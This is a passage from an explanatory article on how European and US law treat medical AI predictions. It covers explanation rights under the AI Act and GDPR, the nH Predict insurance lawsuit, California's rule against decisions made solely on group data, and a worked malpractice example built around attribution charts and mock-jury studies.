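| Articles 13 and 14 for uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage | December 2, 2027 |
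| Articles 13 and 14 for products under Annex I, including medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Article 86, on explanations for affected people | August 2, 2026 |

Device makers had hoped to follow only the device regulations. According to Taylor Wessing, the European Parliament proposed moving those regulations to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where most of the Act would not apply directly, but the final compromise left them in Section A. Team-NB, the association of bodies that certify devices, plays down the difference in its statement *Artificial intelligence* because it expects that lawmakers would have copied the same requirements into the device regulations if they had been moved.

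These requirements could still change in two ways. The amended Act allows the Commission to limit specific duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where the device rules already give equal or better protection. Osborne Clarke's text gives the Commission's deadline for specifying these cases as August 2, 2027, while Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives August 2, 2028. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed a revision of the Medical Device Regulation that would move devices to Section B. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Provisional Deal Announced* predicts that the long-term answer will come from a separate process of this kind.

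### Who has a right to an explanation

Under *Article 86*, as the Commission publishes it, a person may ask the deployer of an AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

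But the right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, and diagnosis isn't one of them. The health-related entries in the annex are:

- deciding who is eligible for public benefits and services, including healthcare
- assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance
- sorting emergency calls and triaging emergency patients.

A patient whose place in an emergency queue depended on a risk score could therefore use Article 86 for that score, but not for software that reads her chest X-ray, unless that software is also part of the triage system.

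It is somewhat unclear when even the triage patient could first invoke Article 86. Lawmakers did not postpone the article, so on its face it has applied since August 2, 2026. But the provisions that classify Annex III systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027, and a hospital could argue that no system falls under the article until then.

The explanation would also be limited in content. The hospital has to describe the system's role in the decision. "The score put you in the second-highest category, and a nurse confirmed it" might be enough, although it doesn't reveal whether the score came from the patient's breathing or her age. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that people must learn more than this, enough to challenge a decision effectively.

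European data protection law may entitle patients to more information than Article 86 of the EU AI Act does. Article 86 applies only where no other EU law grants the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program on algorithms and society, reads this as a reference to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR let a person demand meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision that significantly affects her.

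In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what that information must include (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must disclose the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

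This is effectively a counterfactual explanation, and for Patient A it would show that the score depends on both the group and the finding. Of all the European rules, this one comes closest to what the clinician needs. But the right belongs to the patient, and Article 22 covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so it probably doesn't cover a diagnosis when the clinician weighs the score with other evidence.

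### A tool that predicts days of care

Insurance rules address the difference between group and patient more directly, largely because of nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital and plays no part in diagnosis. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes how the program compares a new patient with a database of about six million others and returns a number of days.

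Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict tool to deny care that patients were entitled to. UnitedHealth has said the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

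The complaint over nH Predict alleges that patients who appealed got about 90% of the denials reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. News reports often call the 90% figure the program's error rate. A reversal rate that high is alarming, but we can infer very little from it about the program's accuracy because so few patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong, so the share of wrong denials could in principle be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, but many of them may also be too ill to try.

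Since 2024, federal rules have required private insurers that provide Medicare benefits to decide whether care is medically necessary based on the individual's circumstances, including medical history, the physician's recommendations and clinical notes. The change came too late to apply to Lokken's case. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, told insurers that an algorithm does not comply if it bases coverage decisions on a larger dataset instead of these facts about the patient. An insurer may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but it may not end the care based on the prediction alone.

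California went further with Senate Bill 1120, passed in 2024. It applies to *utilization review*, in which an insurer decides whether to pay for care that a provider has requested. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) summarizes the duties. A tool must base its decision, as applicable, on the patient's medical history, the individual circumstances that the provider presents and other relevant clinical information, and not "solely on a group dataset". Only a licensed physician or other competent health professional may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity.

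These rules do not cover diagnosis. A hospital in California could use a diagnostic program that ignored the patient's findings without breaking the rule on group datasets, although an insurer could not use the same program to decide on payment. The department's guidance also describes a federal rule that applies to both hospitals and insurers that receive federal money. They may not discriminate by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability when they use tools that support clinical decisions, and they must keep looking for the risk of discrimination and reducing it. The rule requires them to examine how a tool treats groups, but not to establish whether a prediction also depends on the patient's findings.

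### What "solely on a group dataset" can mean

Read literally, the phrase could ban every statistical model, because these models learn from group data what a fracture or an infection implies. The legislature plainly did not intend a ban, since it also set out how insurers may use these tools. The test therefore can't be whether a model learned from group data.

An interpretation that only requires a tool to receive information about the individual would be too weak, though it would be easy to check and a lawyer for an insurer might prefer it. The medical model LLaVA-Med received every patient's X-ray and answered Yes regardless. A tool could also take only age, sex and the main diagnosis, and output the average stay for people in that category. The insurer could still truthfully say that all three inputs came from the patient's own record.

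A more sensible test is whether the determination depends on the patient's clinical circumstances. The output should change when those circumstances change and the patient's group stays the same. Patient A's prediction passes this test, but the prediction for Patient C, whom nobody has examined, fails. The word "solely" still allows the group to have a large influence, as it does for Patient A.

An auditor who follows this reading can test a tool without separating the prior from the evidence, but she has to decide which inputs count as clinical circumstances. If she treated the number of tests a doctor had ordered as one and varied it, a tool that responded only to doctors' suspicions would pass.

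### A test an auditor could run

The department's guidance requires insurers to open their tools to inspection and periodically review how the tools perform, but it does not prescribe a test. An intervention test would fit the wording of the law.

A tool might place two 85-year-old women with hip fractures in the same group, even though one is recovering normally and the other has an infected wound and cannot stand. Clinicians who have not seen the tool's output might estimate that the first woman needs 14 more days of care and the second needs 28.

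| | Recovering normally | Infected wound | Difference | Share of clinicians' difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' estimates | 14 days | 28 days | 14 days | 100% |
| Tool that returns the group average | 17 days | 17 days | 0 | 0% |
| Tool that barely uses the record | 17 days | 17.5 days | 0.5 days | 4% |
| Tool that responds to the record | 14 days | 26 days | 12 days | 86% |

The first tool relies solely on the group. The second technically does not, because its difference of half a day is greater than zero, so an insurer could defend it under the rule's literal wording. A regulator who wants the rule to protect patients would have to set a minimum difference, such as half of the difference that clinicians see. Any such minimum is arbitrary, but without one a developer could comply by adding a trivial term to the model.

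The auditor would need many pairs of patients, including pairs with the same clinical needs, to measure how much the output varies when it shouldn't. She should also report results by condition, because an average can hide a failure, as it did for the X-ray models.

Such a test is easier to run on an insurer's tool than on a diagnostic scan, because most of the inputs have names. But the auditor can only vary facts that the tool takes in. If the tool reads only billing codes, a letter from the surgeon saying that the bone has slipped out of place will not change the prediction. The law requires the decision to take account of what the provider presents, so the insurer could break the law even if its tool passes the test.

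### Who made the decision

A tool that responds to a patient's details does not help her if the employee reviewing her case has to follow its prediction. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built nH Predict, set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that employees who missed it risked discipline. If the target applied to each patient, employees could adjust a 20-day prediction by less than five hours to account for anything the tool had missed. If it applied to the average stay, they could have offset longer stays for some patients with shorter stays for others.

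An auditor should therefore also examine the final decisions. If reviewers almost never overrule the tool, even for patients whose letters describe complications, their approval adds little to the prediction. The rate alone isn't enough to show this, because reviewers would also rarely overrule a very good tool.

The lawsuit is mainly about who made the coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota allowed part of it to continue. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, the surviving claims concern UnitedHealthcare's promise in its coverage documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win without proving anything about how nH Predict weighs a patient's age against an infection. If physicians really did decide, the plaintiffs could lose even if the tool's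 predictions were poor.

The court has nevertheless given the plaintiffs access to information that patients and clinicians seldom get. On March 9, 2026, it ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the nH Predict tool works and "whether it was designed to supplant physician decision-making" (quoted in National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims*, 2026). The court refused the request for documents on the tool's financial benefits and on employee incentives, so the plaintiffs may find it harder to show how much pressure reviewers were under.

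In the summer of 2026, the case was still some way from trial. In May, the court extended the deadlines for expert evidence on whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of all affected patients. UnitedHealth then asked to add a defense based on the doctrine that courts should not award damages that would in effect change a rate filed with a regulator. In August, the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objected that the deadline for new defenses had passed more than a year earlier.

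## What an explanation proves after a patient is harmed

Lawyers examine a prediction long after the clinician used it, when everyone knows what happened to the patient. An attribution chart on file looks like obvious evidence. Suppose a 34-year-old woman, Patient D, sees a doctor about rectal bleeding. A program estimates her probability of bowel cancer at 2%. The clinic orders a colonoscopy at 5% or more, so the doctor reassures her and sends her home. Fourteen months later, another doctor finds a cancer that has spread, and Patient D sues.

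In this invented case, 0.2% of patients in D's age group have the disease, compared with 2% of older patients, and bleeding has a likelihood ratio of 10. The SHAP chart on file compares D with older patients who have no informative findings:

$$-3.89-2.32\ (\text{age})+2.30\ (\text{bleeding})=-3.91$$

An older patient with the same bleeding would have scored 17% and had the colonoscopy. D had also told the doctor about losing six kilograms without trying, but the program has no input for weight loss.

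### What the chart establishes about the program

D's lawyer wants to argue that the program scored her low because of her age. The chart on file supports that, but the developer's expert could compare D with reference patients her age and produce a chart of the same score that doesn't attribute it to age.

| | Older reference patients | Reference patients of D's age |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −3.89 (2%) | −6.21 (0.2%) |
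| Age | −2.32 | 0 |
| Bleeding | +2.30 | +2.30 |
| Total | −3.91 (2%) | −3.91 (2%) |

Both charts are correct. A jury that saw only the second might conclude that D's age had nothing to do with her score.

Rerunning the program avoids this dispute. With D's saved inputs and the same version of the software, an expert can change her age and get 17%, or make the bleeding uninformative and get 0.2%. So the program did use the bleeding, and it would have recommended a colonoscopy for an older woman.

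None of this shows that 2% was wrong. If the program is well calibrated, one in 50 patients with this score has cancer, and D may have been that patient. But suppose the clinic mostly sees patients referred by other doctors, and 1% of its young patients have the disease instead of 0.2%. D's score should then have been about 9%, well above the threshold. The chart would look the same in both situations, so an expert could tell them apart only from other patients' outcomes. Among 1,000 young patients with bleeding, the program would predict 20 cancers, but in the second situation about 92 patients would have cancer.

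### Evidence about a class and evidence about a person

American courts often face the problem of applying research on groups to one person. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, distinguish two kinds of expert evidence. *Framework evidence* describes what is true in general, such as how often people with a certain exposure develop a disease. *Diagnostic evidence* applies the general finding to the case at hand. (They use "diagnostic" more broadly than doctors do.)

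One of their examples is close to D's case. A 38-year-old woman with breast cancer sues a doctor who did not recommend a mammogram. The defense expert testifies that the best age for a mammogram is between 40 and 50, according to research. The plaintiff's expert knows the research, but says that in his experience with hundreds of patients, some with similar histories, this woman should have had one at 35. The first expert gives framework evidence, and the second gives diagnostic evidence.

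Faigman and colleagues want courts to apply different standards to general claims and claims about an individual, because a general claim can be sound when the claim about the individual is not. Psychologists know a lot about why eyewitnesses make mistakes, for example, but nearly all agree that their research cannot show whether a particular witness is mistaken. They couldn't even defend a statement that the witness is 27% likely to be right. An expert therefore needs evidence that she can reliably apply general findings to an individual, and experience with the general subject may not be enough. This distinction does not depend on the philosophical idea of individualized evidence, which concerns how a fact is connected to the person.

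Courts are inconsistent in applying the distinction between expert testimony about general research and testimony about particular people. In one federal case, the judge let an expert teach the jury about eyewitness research but not discuss the witnesses. A North Carolina court excluded an expert partly because he had not interviewed the witnesses, though interviews would have been of little use if the science does not support conclusions about individuals.

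In D's case, "cancer is rare at 34" and a general explanation of how SHAP works are both framework evidence. "This score was low because of her age" is diagnostic evidence about the program. Federal judges who decide whether to admit such testimony consider, among other things, whether anyone can test the method and how often it is wrong. The chart does poorly on the second question because the truth of its statement depends on the reference patients, so the statement has no single error rate. The rerun does much better on both. An expert can run the software again with one detail changed, which she could not do with a witness's memory.

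### Whether the doctor acted reasonably

A malpractice claim depends on the doctor's conduct. In *Explaining decisions without explainability?* (McCradden and Stedman, 2024), an AI ethicist and a lawyer explain that malpractice requires that someone failed to meet a duty of care and that harm resulted. The standard is what a similarly situated physician with similar resources would have done in the same circumstances, so a doctor can meet it even if the patient is harmed.

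McCradden and Stedman conclude that a clinician can meet this standard without an explanation of the prediction. Judges have traditionally considered all the evidence available to the clinician in light of the patient's situation, and an AI output is unlikely to be the only evidence. They also doubt that post-hoc methods reliably explain a single prediction, and argue that such explanations may even do harm. They cite an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues in which wrong AI recommendations worsened clinicians' judgment most when the software listed the patient's features that supposedly supported them. Finally, they object that explanations draw attention to the tool and away from the patient.

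They illustrate the standard with two patients whom a program rates equally ready to leave the hospital. One lives nearby and has good insurance. The other lives in a rural area, is underinsured and tends not to seek care when she needs it. If the prediction is wrong, the rural patient is in much more danger, and a court might expect the doctor to have considered that. An explanation of why the program scored the two patients the same would not have helped the doctor.

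Applied to D, this argument makes the weight loss more important than the chart. A court would ask whether a careful doctor who knew about the bleeding and the weight loss would have ordered a colonoscopy, or at least a second appointment. It might also compare the danger of missing a cancer with the smaller risks of the procedure.

Defenders of explanations, including Hatherley and colleagues, say explanations give clinicians something to cite. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* quotes a related argument that clinicians need the means to justify their judgments because they are responsible for weighing the evidence. Some lawyers expected courts to agree. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* cites a prediction by Hacker and colleagues that contract and tort law would probably make explainability a prerequisite.

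D's doctor could use the chart to testify that the program had counted the bleeding and that the score was low because bowel cancer is rare at 34. That is true, and a better reason than the 2% score alone, but she could have given it from published disease rates without the chart. If she had looked at the chart, D's lawyer could point out that it listed only age and bleeding, so she knew or should have known that the score left out the weight loss. The chart would then help D more than the doctor. If she never opened it, it is not evidence of her reasoning.

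Still, McCradden and Stedman's standard requires the doctor to know something about the score, because they advise physicians to consider what the output adds to the overall picture. If she doesn't know that the program already uses age, she may count age twice and lower D's 2% to about 0.2%, the figure before anyone asked about bleeding. A list of inputs would prevent this mistake as well as a chart would.

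So McCradden and Stedman seem right that a court can judge the doctor without an explanation of D's score. The defenders are right that she needed to know what the score included, but this supports a much simpler disclosure than they usually have in mind.

The hospital may also owe D an account of what happened. In Britain, healthcare organizations have a statutory duty to be open with patients after harm. *Algorithmic Opacity, Clinical Justification, and the Duty of Candour in AI-Assisted Care* raises the question of how they can meet that duty when the software is opaque. D would need to hear that the program never received the weight loss and that a doctor decided against the test; showing her the chart would not be enough.

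### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people decided whether a radiologist was liable for missing an abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. These are the results for a case about a brain bleed.

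| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate | About one-third |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly three-quarters |

D's case resembles the second row, since the program and the doctor both missed the cancer. With roughly 260 people in each group, the six-point difference from the first row could easily be chance. The error rate, given as the *false omission rate* (the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong), had a much larger effect. D's doctor could offer a similar figure, that 2% of patients with D's score have cancer. This figure describes a group of patients and does not show how the program reached D's score.

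In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team then asked 282 people to judge a case in which the AI correctly flagged a scan and the radiologist overruled it. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient. When he had also read it before seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) did. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a first reading would help a radiologist if the AI had missed the problem too, as in D's case.

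Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that results like these discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Patients then undergo unnecessary scans and tests.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) included German physicians as well as laypeople, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy harmed her. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

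| Doctor's decision | US laypeople | German physicians | German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Rejected advice to give the standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Followed advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Rejected advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

(The journal prints the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a typo, since the scale has seven points.) A doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose gave a nonstandard one, so the first two rows differ both in the treatment and in whether the doctor followed the AI. Comparing the same treatment with and without the AI's support is more informative. Among US laypeople, the AI's support raised the rating by 0.42 points for either dose. This effect is modest and comes from one story about treatment. The researchers also excluded almost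 half of the American participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

None of these experiments showed jurors an attribution chart, but research on human experts suggests that a neat chart might sway them whether or not it is faithful to the model. In *The Message or the Messenger*, mock jurors more often reached the verdict an expert's testimony supported when they found the explanation satisfying, even though the researchers had kept its content essentially the same.

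### No decided case to go by

In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported in November that these doctors may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The evidence comes from mock juries, as Das notes in *Radiologists who disagree with AI seem to lose in mock jury trials*. No court appears to have decided a malpractice case that depended on a diagnostic AI's advice. In October 2025, an executive of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics (2025) that there was no documented American case with AI central to the claim. In September 2026, Tacconelli and colleagues still described real negligence cases as too few to study. Most malpractice claims settle privately, so some disputes over AI may have ended without becoming public.

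Recent rulings in related cases concern access to documents. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* describes two lawsuits over TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's sinuses. Two patients had strokes after injuries to a carotid artery. One alleges that the system showed the surgeon the wrong instrument position. The owner of the company that added AI to the system says there is no evidence linking it to the injuries. On September 21, 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected the company's petition over redacted documents, without deciding whether the system had caused any injury.

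### Whether the delay caused the injury

Even if the doctor was careless, D has to prove that the carelessness caused her cancer to spread. American courts distinguish *general causation*, whether something can cause an injury in anyone, from *specific causation*, whether it caused this plaintiff's injury. *Differential Etiology* explains that studies of groups can establish general causation, but that the plaintiff must also show that specific causation is more likely than not.

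Suppose bowel cancer like D's spreads in 10 of 100 patients diagnosed promptly and in 40 of 100 diagnosed 14 months late. If delay never prevents the cancer from spreading, it accounts for 30 of the 40 cases, so there is a 75% chance that it caused D's cancer to spread. If the cancer instead spreads in 30 of 100 patients diagnosed promptly, the chance is only 25%, and D would probably lose unless the court compensates patients for a lost chance. The reference class problem also applies here, because the numbers depend on which patients count as having a cancer like D's.

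The chart has no bearing on any of this. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* warns that opaque software makes it hard to determine causation after an error. That is true of what caused the score, but the opacity doesn't make it harder to determine how fast a tumor grew. The court also has to know whether the score influenced the doctor. If she had decided against a colonoscopy before she saw the score, a defective program may have caused no harm.

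### The new European product liability rules

D could also sue the developer. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, expressly including software, and a claimant doesn't have to show that the manufacturer was careless. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. (The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* gives December 9, the date before lawmakers corrected it in May 2026.) The 1985 directive still covers older products, so this example assumes that D's clinic uses a program released in 2027.

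A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. D would normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive helps her in several ways:

- If her claim is plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court may also require the developer to present it in an easily understandable form.
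- The court presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
- Once D has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, provided that D shows they are likely.

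The developer can rebut each presumption. Under the last one, D must still show that a defect is likely, and a missed cancer alone would not show that when one in 50 patients with her score has the disease. The comparison of 92 actual cancers with 20 predicted ones would be strong evidence of a defect, but a chart with a large bar for age would not be, because using age is normal in medicine.

The requirement that evidence be understandable could also let a developer hand over a clear chart when D's expert needs the program itself. D should ask for the version of the program that scored her, the disease rates in its training data and its results for patients her age. If the developer has deleted that version, it is unclear whether the court would presume a defect, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence the developer has.

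The doctor's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the developer owes D. But the directive doesn't help D against the doctor, because national law governs claims based on fault. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have added common rules on disclosure and proof for those claims, according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*. The European Commission announced in its 2025 work program that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

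In Britain, the Medical Protection Society, which represents doctors, warns that doctors may bear full liability for software's mistakes. According to Arab48's *بريطانيا* (2026), the society wants the government to treat AI systems as products under the Consumer Protection Act of 1987, so that developers share the liability. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against English hospitals, is preparing guidance.

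### Records that would help more

A chart made after the harm to explain the diagnosis may describe a newer version of the program, and whoever makes it knows which result would be convenient. Records from the day of the decision would be more useful, and most cost little to keep.

| Record | What it would settle in D's case |
|---|---|
| Inputs as the program received them, including missing values | That it received age and bleeding but not weight loss |
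| Program version and settings | What the same program returns if her age or bleeding changes |
| What the screen displayed, and when the doctor opened it | What she could have known when she decided |
| Reference set and attribution method, if there was a chart | What the −2.32 for age is measured against |
| Local disease rate by age, and outcomes of patients with similar scores | Whether 2% was right for patients like D at this clinic |
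| Doctor's own assessment and reasons | Whether she considered the weight loss |

The hospital can collect the first four automatically. The fifth takes continuing work because somebody has to find out what happened to patients the clinic sent home. European time limits on liability claims are a guide to how long to keep all five. A manufacturer can face a claim up to 10 years after its product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

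Only the doctor can supply the last record, a note of her own reasoning. McCradden and Stedman advise clinicians to document their reasons thoroughly, and Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim* reports that insurers want notes written at the time on why a clinician agreed or disagreed with the software. The note should give her view before she saw the score, what the score included, and what it left out. For D, it could be this short: "Bleeding, 6 kg weight loss. I would investigate. Program gives 2%, which includes her age but not the weight loss." A doctor who had written that would probably have ordered the colonoscopy.
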